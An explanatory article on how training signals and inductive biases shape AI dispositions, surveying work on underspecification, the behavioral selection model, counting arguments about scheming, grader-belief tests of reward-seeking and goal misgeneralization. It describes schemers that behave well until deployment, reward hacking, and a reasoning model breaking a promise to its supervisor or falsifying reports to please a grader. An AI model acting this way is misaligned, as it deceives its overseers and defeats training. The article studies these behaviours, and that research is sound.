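# How architecture, starting weights and training signals shape a model's dispositions

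## What a training signal can and cannot determine

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs on a set of examples are close to what its developers want. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, develop regular habits during training that vary from model to model, such as admitting uncertainty or agreeing with whoever is asking. Developers shape these habits mostly by scoring outputs. Researchers disagree about how far those scores determine a model's lasting tendencies, and how much depends on the network's design, its starting weights and other features of training.

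A *disposition* is a stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations, including situations absent from training. Philosophers also use the word for ordinary objects. A glass has a disposition to shatter when struck even if nobody ever strikes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) explains that two objects can differ in their dispositions because of what they would do, even if they never do it. Actual behaviour can also mislead. Packing material keeps a struck glass whole, though on the usual view the glass is as fragile as before. People who measure AI systems often speak of propensities instead. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. It estimates propensities from answers to test items, which are evidence about a disposition but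 cover only the situations somebody thought to test.

### How training works, and what it leaves open

Nearly all training of neural networks uses gradient descent. A loss function turns the network's errors on some examples into a single number. The algorithm uses calculus to find the gradient, the direction of weight change that would raise that number fastest, and moves the weights a small step the opposite way. The learning rate sets the size of the step. Training repeats this many thousands of times.

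In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training a network by gradient descent on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good responses. The loss is high when the network gives a demonstrated response a low probability. In reinforcement learning, the network produces its own responses, a person or a program scores them, and each update makes the high-scoring responses more probable. The *training signal* is the feedback that such methods compute from a model's outputs, in the form of labels, demonstrations or rewards.

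Several different rules can fit a training signal equally well, so many different networks can earn the same score. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this condition its current name, *underspecification*, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They repeatedly trained working systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, changing arbitrary details such as the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a run). The resulting models did equally well on ordinary test data but differed on stress tests, which measure behaviour under changed conditions.

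Flawed training data cannot explain that variation. Such flaws can lead a model to learn the wrong thing. For example, doctors had drawn ink marks around suspicious skin lesions, and a network that diagnosed cancer from photographs came to rely on the ink. But a flaw of that kind should appear in every run on the same data. When runs with identical data and scoring produce different behaviour, the difference must come from something else.

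The general term for that something is *inductive bias*, which covers everything other than the training data and its labels or rewards that influences which solution training finds. The definition comes from Mitchell's 1980 one, which Gordon and DesJardins quote in a survey of the field: "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from strict consistency with the examples.

### Two features that always agree

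A model with two weights is enough to show the division of labour. Let the input be a pair of numbers, x₁ and x₂, and let the output be

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

Suppose a linear model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and in every training example both features equal the target. For example, x₁ might record whether an answer is true and x₂ whether the grader believes it, with a grader who makes no mistakes during training. The output is then (w₁ + w₂)x₁, so any weights that sum to 1 fit the training data perfectly, including (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). For a true answer that the grader does not believe (x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0), these three pairs give outputs of 1, 0 and 0.5.

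By the chain rule, the gradient for each weight is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, times the feature that weight multiplies. The two features are equal, so the gradients are equal, and every step changes w₁ and w₂ by the same amount. The difference w₁ − w₂ therefore keeps its starting value. This remains true if a human rating or a reward replaces squared error, because any feedback on the output affects both weights through the same derivative. Different feedback can change how fast the weights move and where their sum settles.

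Suppose two runs train on the single example (1, 1) with target 1, using half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.1. The first run starts from weights (0, 0). Its output is 0, which is too low by 1, so the first step leads to (0.1, 0.1) and the next to (0.18, 0.18). Training ends at (0.5, 0.5). The second run starts from (0.6, −0.6), where the output is also 0. Its first two steps lead to (0.7, −0.5) and (0.78, −0.42), and training ends at (1.1, −0.1). The two runs have the same output on the training example and the same loss at every step, so a developer watching those numbers could not tell the runs apart. But on the input (0, 1), the first finished model gives 0.5 and the second gives −0.1.

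Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) state the general result in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*. If gradient descent on a linear model with squared error or a similar loss reaches zero loss, it stops at the zero-loss solution nearest to its starting weights. This is because each gradient is a weighted sum of training inputs, so the weights can move only in directions that those inputs span. Here the only such direction is (1, 1).

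### Other influences on the end point

The table gives the end point under several changes to the set-up. Each pair gives the effective weights on features 1 and 2, which are also the model's outputs on (1, 0) and (0, 1).

| Set-up | Effective weights after training | What moved the end point |
|---|---|---|
| Start at (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | baseline |
| Start at (0.6, −0.6) | (1.1, −0.1) | starting weights |
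| Start at (0.06, −0.06) | (0.56, 0.44) | initial scale |
| Start at zero, feature 1 read with gain 3 | (0.9, 0.1) | architecture |
| The same, with steps that use only the gradient's sign | (0.75, 0.25) | optimizer |
| Start at (0.6, −0.6), with weak weight decay | close to (0.5, 0.5) | regularization |
| Any of these starts, plus the example (1, 0) with target 1 | (1, 0) | training signal |

In the row on architecture, the model computes 3v₁x₁ + v₂x₂, which can express the same functions as before. But the gain of 3 makes the gradient for v₁ three times as large as the gradient for v₂, and then multiplies v₁ by three again in the output, so the effective weights grow in the ratio 9 to 1. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) uses the term "soft inductive bias" for a preference among solutions that fit equally well, and contrasts it with a hard restriction on what the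 model can represent. A single shared weight, f(x) = w(x₁ + x₂), would be a hard restriction in this example. That model always ends at (0.5, 0.5), and it could not fit the extra example in the last row however long it trained.

The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into steps. An optimizer that ignores the size of each gradient moves v₁ and v₂ equally, which removes one of the two factors of three. The choice of optimizer also matters outside toy models. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) trained small image networks on several tasks in turn, from the same starting weights, with different optimizers. The Shampoo optimizer produced networks that used fewer dimensions for their internal representations and forgot less of the earlier tasks.

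Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The data still push both weights equally, so nothing offsets the decay of the difference between them. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay strength of 0.01, the difference shrinks by a thousandth per step, falling from 1.2 to about 0.44 after a thousand steps and eventually to nothing. The weights settle just below (0.5, 0.5), because decay also pulls them slightly away from the best fit. Weight decay favours small weights, which don't always treat the features equally. In the model with gain 3, the smallest weights that fit give (0.9, 0.1). Weight decay and initial scale also affect delayed generalization, in which a network fits its training data long before it does well on new inputs.

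The last row shows that the training signal can fully determine the weights. One example in which the features differ requires w₁ to be 1, and the older examples require the sum to be 1, which leaves only one solution. How often the new example appears still matters in practice. If it makes up one in a hundred training examples in the plain model, the weights approach their final values about 400 times more slowly in the direction that separates the features than in the direction the features share. A run that stops when the average loss looks low may therefore keep much of its starting difference.

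Work on learning dynamics has a formula that keeps the two contributions apart. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) breaks down the effect of a training step on some other input into factors. One of them, G, carries the direction and strength of the push from the signal. Another, K, measures how similar the trained input and the other input are in terms of the model's gradients. Leaving aside a further factor that converts scores into probabilities, training on x changes the output on x′ by roughly

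−(learning rate) × K(x′, x) × G(x).

In the plain two-weight model, K is 1 between (1, 0) and (1, 1), and 2 between (1, 1) and itself, so the output on (1, 0) moves half as far as the output on (1, 1). With gain 3, the values are 9 and 10, so it moves nine-tenths as far. G comes from feedback on outputs, while K depends on the architecture and, in deep networks, on the current weights.

### Why the order of the data can matter

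In the plain model, gradient descent ends at the same weights whatever the order of the examples. The order changes the path, but every update is a multiple of some training input, and only one point reachable from the starting weights by such updates fits all the data. This holds only if the examples are consistent. If the same input appeared once with target 1 and once with target 0, a fixed learning rate would leave the weights closer to fitting whichever target came last.

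In a deep network the gradient on one example depends on where earlier examples have moved the weights. Write g_A and g_B for the gradients on examples A and B, H_A and H_B for the matrices of second derivatives, which describe how those gradients change as the weights move, and η for the learning rate. Training on A and then B, compared with B and then A, leaves the weights apart by about

η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B).

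The post *the training example lie bracket* names the effect of swapping two training steps and computes it for an actual network. The effect is small for a single pair of steps. It also occurs in linear models, but there it disappears as training converges, because every order leads to the same solution. A deep network's loss has many separate low regions, and a small deviation can lead a run to a different one.

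In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) trained networks on arithmetic modulo 9973, using 0.3% of the possible inputs, and varied only the order of the examples. Two orders that stayed the same on every pass through the data, one of them random, led to 99.5% accuracy on unseen inputs after 487 and 659 passes. When the examples were reshuffled on each pass, accuracy was 0.30% after 5,000 passes. This is one small task with an unusually regular structure, so the size of the effect may not carry over to language models. *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* starts from the premise that order can matter in language models too, and predicts good sequences for the datasets used to adapt a model without trying every sequence.

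Starting weights have a similar influence in deep networks. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) copied a network partway through training, perturbed one copy, and trained both on identical data in the same order. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to send the copies to different minima, separated by a barrier of higher loss. The same change had far less effect later in training. Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable, although more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable. Networks at different minima may still have the same dispositions, because two networks can compute the same function with their neurons arranged differently.

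### Where signal ends and bias begins

The candidate influences are therefore architecture, starting weights, initial scale, regularization, data order and the training signal. The optimizer is closely related to the first few. These influences are easy to sort into signal and bias in the two-weight model, but harder to sort in other models.

Weight decay belongs with the biases rather than the training signal, although most textbooks present it as part of the loss. Its gradient depends only on the weights. The algorithm can compute it without running the model on any input, so it contains no information about behaviour.

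Data augmentation, by contrast, has to count as signal if the question is what scoring outputs can achieve. It means training on transformed copies of each example, so it acts on the weights through scored outputs on additional inputs, as the example (1, 0) did. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) classes it as a sort of inductive bias, because someone has to know which transformations are harmless, and *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018) also lists it among the biases, next to weight decay. That classification reflects where the knowledge comes from.

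Whether starting weights count as bias or as the product of a training signal depends on the stage of training under study. A language model begins fine-tuning with weights that pretraining produced, so the signal of one stage becomes part of the bias of the next. Reinforcement learning mixes bias and signal within a single stage, because the model's weights determine which responses it produces, and a reward can only strengthen a response that the model has tried.

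### Three things "invariant" can mean

Much of what developers want from a disposition is that something irrelevant should make no difference. A classifier should give the same label to a photograph when it is upside down, and a chatbot should give the same medical answer when the question comes with flattery. Write g for the irrelevant change, so that gx is the altered input. Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, uses the standard definition: a function f is invariant if

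f(gx) = f(x)

for every such change g and every input x. Claims about trained models often blur which inputs "every" covers, and whether f is the right thing to examine.

Invariance *on the training inputs* requires the equation to hold only for examples the model trained on, while invariance *on new inputs* requires it to hold for other examples too. In the two-weight model, let g swap the two features. Every training input has equal features, so swapping changes nothing, and the model is invariant on the training inputs whatever its weights. On the new input (1, 0), the model gives w₁, and after the swap it gives w₂, so the model with weights (0.5, 0.5) is invariant and the one with weights (1.1, −0.1) is not. Real networks that Lyle trained on rotated images showed the same difference, varying more under rotation when the images were of an unfamiliar kind.

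Invariance *of internal states* concerns what happens before the output. A network works in layers, so its output can be written f(x) = r(h(x)), where h gives the activations of some hidden layer and r is the rest of the computation. The internal counterpart of the equation is

h(gx) = h(x).

If swapping the inputs doesn't change a layer through which all the information passes, it doesn't change any later layer or the output either, because the rest of the model receives the same thing in both cases. But a swap can leave the output unchanged while changing an earlier layer. Suppose the two-weight model has a hidden layer that stores the products w₁x₁ and w₂x₂ separately, and an output that adds them. At weights (0.5, 0.5), a swap never changes the output, but it can change the hidden layer, which holds (0.5, 0) for the input (1, 0) and (0, 0.5) for the input (0, 1). Further training that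 changed only the final addition, say by doubling its second term, would make the swap affect the output again.

Another network could compute the same function by adding x₁ and x₂ in its first layer and halving the sum afterwards. Swapping x₁ and x₂ would not change its hidden state. Additional examples, such as (1, 0) with target 0.5, can force a model to compute this function. But the two networks will get the same score on any set of examples, because their outputs agree on every input.

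## The view that good behaviour leaves the motive open

A coding assistant that passes all its tests in training may do so to help its user, to earn reward, or to get through training with some other aim intact. The feedback on its outputs is the same in all three cases. Some researchers conclude that good behaviour in training is weak evidence about motive, and that biases in the training process determine which of these motives the model develops.

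A model has the *motive* X if it tends to choose actions that, according to its internal representation of the situation, lead to X. For example, an agent trained on the video game CoinRun learned to run to the right end of the level, where the coin was, and kept running there after researchers moved the coin.

### Selection by behaviour

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, developed this view in 2025 as the behavioral selection model. Its basic unit is the cognitive pattern, a computation inside a network that affects what the network does. A robot might have one that makes grabbing more likely whenever litter is near the centre of its camera image. A pattern's influence is how much the network's actions would change without it. Reinforcement learning strengthens the computations that produce rewarded actions. A pattern therefore gains influence when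 it causes behaviour that leads to the pattern being selected.

Mallen and Shlegeris trace this process with a causal graph. In their main example, a coding agent earns reward for each test its program passes, plus a score from a reward model, a second network that rates the work. The agent's actions affect the tests and the score, which determine the reward, and the reward determines which patterns still have influence when the developer deploys the model. A motive is fit to the extent that a model with that motive would cause the motive to have influence in deployment. A pattern that aims to raise the reward number in a log file gains nothing by editing the file, because training does not use the file. But if its best option is to pass the tests, it does as well as a pattern that aims to pass them.

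Several quite different motives reach the maximum on this graph. A *reward-seeker* aims at the reward itself, and writes code that passes the tests because passing is rewarded. A *schemer* aims at something that comes after selection, such as long-term power, and passes the tests because developers would retrain or discard a model that failed them. A *kludge*, Mallen and Shlegeris's term for a mixture of context-specific drives with no single aim behind them, can also earn the full reward. One drive makes tests pass, another produces explanations that the reward model rates highly, and another exploits a faulty test when there is one.

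All of these models could submit the same code in training, but they would behave differently if a developer credibly offered a high reward for something harmful, such as deleting a colleague's work. The reward-seeker would accept. A competent schemer would refuse, because accepting would lead the developer to train the tendency away before release. The mixture's response would depend on how its drives combined in an unfamiliar setting. If nobody was watching and the models had a real chance to take control of the company's servers, the schemer would be the most dangerous, while a reward-seeker might well carry on as if someone were still scoring it.

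The motive the developer wanted may score worse than the others. When a test is wrong, a model that does what the user asked will fail it, while models with the other motives will find a way to pass, so the reward favours the wrong motives. If every test is correct, the intended motive scores the same as the others.

Mallen and Shlegeris use the term *implicit priors*, which largely overlaps with inductive bias, for whatever settles such ties. Different priors favour different motives. Reward-seeking and scheming are general strategies, so a network may need fewer parameters to store one of them than to store a long list of special-case drives. But special-case drives take less computation when the model acts, whereas a schemer has to work out why good behaviour serves its aim. Pretraining may favour the intended motive, especially if the developer has described that motive to the model at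 length. Current language models still show the effect of such priors after reinforcement learning. Many finish training without ever trying *reward hacks* (ways of scoring well without doing the task) that would have earned them reward. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore treat fitness like evidence in Bayesian reasoning, which shifts a prior without replacing it.

According to a later clarification, the model has some large omissions. It leaves out reflection, meaning a system's own deliberation about what to pursue, which might be the main cause of AI motives. It also leaves out cultural processes. Systems that share memories or learn from one another while in use could pick up motives that no training run selected, as people do. Path dependence is a further difficulty, already acknowledged in the original version. An AI that loses reward early on for a crude hack may never try the subtler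 version that would have escaped notice, and a graph of a single training episode cannot represent that history. The narrower claim, that different motives can earn the same reward and something other than reward determines which one develops, does not depend on these points.

### How starting probabilities break a tie

Geodesic, an AI safety research group, published a toy model in 2026 of how the starting point can break a tie in reinforcement learning. The model replaces the network with one adjustable number θ_i, called a logit, for each strategy. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

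p_i = e^(θ_i) / (sum of e^(θ_j) over all strategies j).

If strategy i earns reward r_i, the mean reward r̄ is the sum of p_i r_i. Raising θ_i raises p_i at the rate p_i(1 − p_i) and lowers every other p_j at the rate p_i p_j. Adding up these effects on the mean reward gives

∂r̄/∂θ_i = p_i(r_i − r̄).

Exact policy gradient moves each logit in proportion to this quantity. The bracket measures how much better the strategy is than the current average. It is multiplied by p_i because a strategy gets credit only as often as the model uses it.

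Suppose strategies A and B both earn reward 1, and C, which fails at the task, earns 0. Training starts with A at 20%, B at 10% and C at 70%. The mean reward is 0.3, so the logits first move in proportion to 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for A, 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 for B and 0.7 × (−0.3) = −0.21 for C. If the logits of A and B had risen by equal amounts, the ratio of their probabilities would have stayed at 2 to 1. A's logit rises twice as fast, so the ratio grows, and that widens the difference at the next step. In the limit of very small steps, training follows this path:

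| C (reward 0) | A (reward 1) | B (reward 1) | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 10% | 2.0 |
| 50% | 35.5% | 14.5% | 2.4 |
| 30% | 53.1% | 16.9% | 3.1 |
| 10% | 75.1% | 14.9% | 5.0 |
| 1% | 92.5% | 6.5% | 14.2 |

Two quantities that never change along the path determine these figures. For both A and B, r_i − r̄ equals p_C, so their logits rise at the rates p_A p_C and p_B p_C. Dividing one rate by the other gives

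dθ_A/dθ_B = p_A/p_B = e^(θ_A − θ_B),

and it follows that e^(−θ_A) − e^(−θ_B) stays constant. The three rates also add up to zero, so the sum of the logits stays constant too. Write a, b and c for the exponentials of the three logits, and let them start at 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. The two constants then say that 1/b − 1/a = 5 and abc = 0.014. When C is down to 1%, c = (a + b)/99. Solving the three equations gives a ≈ 2.64, b ≈ 0.186 and c ≈ 0.029, and dividing each by their total gives the last row of the table.

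Strategy B never fails, but it ends up less likely than it started. If A and B had swapped starting probabilities, B would have finished at 92.5%, and the mean reward would have been the same at every point. A might stand for helping the user and B for pleasing the grader. As in the two-feature example, the score does not show which is more likely, but here the starting difference grows instead of just persisting.

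The growth depends on the update rule. Some methods cancel the factor p_i, so the logits of A and B rise together, and A and B reach 66% and 33% when C is at 1%. Developers of language models also often add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. At the optimum of reward and penalty combined, each probability is its starting value times a factor that depends only on reward, up to a common scale. Since A and B earn the same reward, they again keep their ratio of 2 to 1. With either change, the starting probabilities still determine which of the two is more likely, but training does not increase the ratio between them.

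Real training also estimates the gradient from a limited number of sampled attempts, so chance affects the outcome. Geodesic simulated many runs that began with two equally good strategies at equal probability. Different runs ended up favouring different strategies, depending on which one the model happened to sample early. Larger batches and a lower learning rate reduced the variation between runs.

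A head start matters less when rewards differ. In another of Geodesic's simulations, honest work succeeds on 80% of tasks and a reward hack always succeeds. If both start out equally likely, the model learns to hack. If the hack starts out rare, the model learns honest work first. For example, if the model starts with 20% honest work, 2% hacking and 78% failure, the mean reward is 0.18. The logit for honest work then rises at a rate of 0.2 × 0.62 = 0.124, while the logit for the hack rises at 0.02 × 0.82 ≈ 0.016. But once honest work dominates, the mean reward is close to 0.8 and only the hack still exceeds it, so enough further training leads to hacking. In this model, a good start can only delay the strategy with the higher reward. With small batches, even the delay is unreliable, because some runs sample the hack early by chance.

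Geodesic represents motives by putting the softmax over internal patterns of thought instead of actions. One pattern is ineffective, one is aligned and one is misaligned. The aligned and misaligned patterns complete the training task equally often, so they tie as A and B do. On other inputs, the misaligned pattern does badly. Three simulated runs with different starting mixtures had indistinguishable training curves, but only the run that began with more of the aligned pattern than the misaligned one generalized well.

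Such ties may be less exact in practice. Geodesic points out that a scheming motive which occasionally defects during training accounts for the rewarded behaviour less well than an honest one, so training may gradually shift credit to the honest motive even if that motive starts out weak. A softmax over three items is also much simpler than a language model, in which one update affects many behaviours at once. In an experiment Geodesic cites, researchers fine-tuned a language model to act as a mixture of policies that responded to different trigger phrases, then applied reinforcement learning to questions containing one phrase. Performance on the same questions with the other phrase fell to zero. Because the researchers had built the model to behave this way, the result shows that such failures can happen, but not how often they happen naturally.

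### Counting the goals that fit

Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* sets out an argument about which motive is more likely, based on counting the goals that would lead to each. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since nearly all of them give it a reason to behave well until training is over. Far more goals therefore lead to scheming than to honest good behaviour, so one should expect training to produce a schemer, other things equal. Carlsmith put more trust in a looser version, in which the many routes to scheming are a reason to give it substantial probability unless something rules it out.

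In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic made a similar count. By his count, there is essentially one way for a model to have exactly the developer's goals built in, several ways for it to have a pointer it uses to look up those goals, and a vast number of ways for it to have other goals but act as if it shared the developer's.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (AI Optimists, 2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalize. They consider a network that learns to add numbers of up to four digits from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers, so roughly 10 to the power of 430 million functions fit all 992 examples. Almost none of these functions adds correctly on other inputs. Counting them would therefore lead us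 to expect the network to memorize its examples and fail on everything else, but in practice networks generalize to new sums.

Networks can represent bad functions, which fit the training data but fail on new data. Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for failing on held-out data, and the resulting networks fitted their training set almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new inputs. Many of them had weights close to those that ordinary training finds. One ordinary training run passed near many such bad solutions and still reached 98.5% accuracy on new data.

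Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possible outcome when nothing seems to favour any of them. The principle gives different answers depending on how the outcomes are divided, and gradient descent does not draw goals at random. They hold that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly. A schemer, by contrast, must change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle sign that nobody is watching. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

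Belrose and Pope also deny that a goal is a separate component of a network that training fills in. They hold that to describe a system's goals is to summarize patterns in its behaviour. On this view, a system that behaves well in every situation it is likely to meet has the right goals in every sense that matters. Someone who thinks good behaviour leaves the motive open can accept this and still worry, because the argument depends on good behaviour in use, and the developer has observed it only in training and tests.

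Hubinger answered that the parody about memorization counts functions, when it should count the programs, or settings of a network's weights, that compute them. Many programs can compute the same function, and a simple function has more of them. Suppose a string of bits specifies each rule, and one rule needs only the first k bits. The remaining bits can be anything, so that rule takes up a fraction 2^(−k) of all strings. A rule that needs 10 bits has 1,024 times the share of a rule that needs 20. Counted this way, a short general rule like addition beats memorization, as it does in practice. This reply defends the counting argument against the parody, but turns it into an argument about simplicity.

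The simplest motive that would explain good behaviour may still be a bad one. Hubinger's talk estimates the size of each class of models by the complexity of its simplest member. A schemer's goal can be very simple, since almost any goal will do, while the developer's goal may take a long description to specify. But comparing goals leaves out the rest of the program. A schemer also needs detailed knowledge of what training rewards, some way to consult it, and enough computation to plan around it. Its whole program could easily be longer than that of a model that just does what it was asked.

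Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, show how training might prefer a simple misaligned solution even when the data point to a complex aligned one. They use singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings can give the same result. Call the simple solution U and the complex one V. After n examples, Bayesian inference favours the region of weights around U over the region around V by log-odds of about

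(ℓ_V − ℓ_U) n + (λ_V − λ_U) log n,

where ℓ is the average loss on the examples and λ measures complexity. If V fits better, the term in n counts against U. If V is more complex, the term in log n counts in U's favour. Suppose that V's loss is lower by 0.01 and its complexity higher by 10. U then has the better odds until n/log n reaches 1,000, which takes about 9,100 examples. If both solutions fit equally well, the loss term vanishes, and more data of the same kind only strengthens the preference for U.

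The formula describes Bayesian inference, which gradient descent resembles only in some respects. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite small transformers (the type of network behind language models) that approached a simpler solution before settling on a more complex one. In that experiment, the simpler solution generalized, while the more complex one memorized. A preference for simplicity can therefore help or hinder the developer, depending on how much complexity each motive adds to an actual network. Neither side of the counting dispute has measured this. A model that has learned from an enormous amount of human writing may already represent human intentions in detail, in which case the intended motive would add much less complexity than it would to an untrained network.

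### Testing what a trained model is after

Testing a finished model's motive is easier than predicting it. In July 2026 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, released a method of testing for one motive, reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what earns reward from the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. If the definition is right, changing those beliefs should change what a reward-seeker does.

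Models sometimes write out their reasoning about what a grader rewards. In an example from the announcement *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a user asks for a random odd number, and a stray block of metadata describes a grader that rewards even ones. The model reasons about the grader and answers 4. But a model can act on a belief without writing it down, and a model that reads about a grader in its prompt may suspect that it is being tested.

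The researchers therefore instilled the beliefs through further training. For each belief, they generated about 4,600 documents describing a world in which it was true, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers. The documents described what somebody preferred but never showed an AI system acting on that preference, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.

A single belief would have given an ambiguous result. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain coding style may infer that users like it too, and adopt the style for their sake. Højmark and colleagues removed this ambiguity by training two copies of each model on opposite pairs of claims. One copy learned, for example, that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. The other learned the reverse. For a feature f, such as double quotation marks, the measure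 is

grader gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f and the rival prefers the opposite) − (rate of f when those preferences are reversed).

The features were matters of style with no right answer. The grader's rivals were users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional European law. A model that ignores both the grader and the rival has a gap of zero, and one that always sides with the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points.

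To check the method, the researchers trained versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please one known party each. On short programming tasks, the test identified the right party every time. The version trained to please graders had a gap of 81 points between graders and users. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the original model already did. The test also responded to reward hacking. After Redwood Research independently trained two models to cheat on programming tests, the average gap on one style feature rose from 33 points to 86 for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model.

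The main experiment used four snapshots of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, from a reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew as training went on. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authority. The rise was clear on some tasks, but the evidence was mixed on two of the sets.

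Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could not finish its work without that tool. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The early snapshot broke its promise 40% of the time after the first set and 24% after the second. The late snapshot broke it 87% and 9% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

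The 87% rate is close to the late snapshot's rate before it read any documents. The large change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty, which reduced broken promises to 9%. A developer who saw only that result would have thought the model was honest. This is the strongest evidence so far that good behaviour can depend on what a model believes about its grader.

The grader gap rose during training, so something in that training favoured attention to the grader. This fits less neatly with the idea that rewarding good behaviour leaves the motive open. Højmark and colleagues suggest that tracking the grader is useful to learn because it helps a model get reward across many environments. Coding graders also make mistakes, and in those cases a model gets more reward for pleasing the grader than for serving the user. If this explanation is right, the rewards themselves favoured pleasing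 the grader, and different rewards might have favoured serving the user.

The test doesn't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from a schemer that pleases the grader for later advantage, since both respond to beliefs about the grader. The rise comes from a single training run and was measured mostly on short programming tasks. Training on the documents might have changed the models in unintended ways, and a more capable model might detect that its beliefs were implanted. Differences in how convincing the documents were could bias the size of any one gap, but they can't explain a change between snapshots trained on the same documents.

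The usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong rule is to add training examples where the wrong rule and the right one disagree. Højmark and colleagues doubt that this would remove reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader scores highly will earn full reward on the new examples too.

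## The view that a broad enough training signal settles the disposition

Adding training examples where a wrong rule and the right one disagree corrects many wrong rules, though it may not remove reward-seeking. Some researchers expect it to correct dispositions in general if the feedback is accurate and covers a wide enough range of situations.

They treat underspecification as a property of a dataset, which more data can change. In the two-feature model, one extra example was enough to fix the weights, and they argue that more data can settle dispositions in the same way. If two models have different dispositions, they would act differently in at least one situation. A developer who includes that situation in training and scores it correctly gives one model a better score. Two models that would act alike in every situation have the same disposition, however they work inside, so there is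 no remaining difference in disposition for inductive bias to determine.

Developers can't include every situation in training, but they may not need to. To fit the training data, a wrong rule needs an exception for each kind of example it gets wrong, so as the examples become more varied, the intended rule eventually becomes the simpler one. This argument still relies on a bias towards simple rules. On this view, the ordinary biases of neural networks are good enough when the training signal is broad.

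The developer still has to find the situations where the rules lead to different behavior, score the model's responses to them correctly, and include them often enough to affect what it learns. Experiments with small game-playing agents show how hard each of these steps is.

### Moving the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the CoinRun agent that kept running to the right end of the level. In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The CoinRun agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward was correct. A program also varied the training levels by generating new obstacles and enemies for each one. But the coin was always at the right end, so the varied levels never separated the goal of reaching the coin from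 the goal of reaching the right end.

When the researchers put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, agents became much more likely to go for the coin, and larger shares helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication that spread the coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level. The agent could then find coins anywhere in a level, even though it had never seen one outside that area during training.

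Langosco and colleagues trained an agent, a mouse in a maze, to reach cheese in the upper right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained it with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, and gradually enlarged the region. The mouse kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

In another maze, the researchers rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line. They then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Training had not favoured colour over shape, so the preference came from the network or the training algorithm. A developer who wanted the agent to follow shape would have needed examples in which the colour varied.

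The same training can produce two wrong goals in one agent. The CoinRun agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward. The critic gave the highest value to positions next to the end wall, where the coin had been in training. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it reached it.

### Searching for the levels that matter

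Langosco and colleagues knew which wrong goal to correct, but developers often don't. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to find useful training levels without knowing the wrong goal in advance. The paper calls a wrong goal that usually leads to the right behaviour a proxy goal. A level is distinguishing if an agent could pursue the proxy goal perfectly there and still fall short of the best possible return on the true goal by more than some amount C.

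Ordinary training maximizes the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and a share α of the levels are distinguishing. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing one, so its average loss is at most α. If training stops once the average return is within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, this agent meets the stopping condition. If a share β of the levels it meets in use are distinguishing, it can lose more than βC on average.

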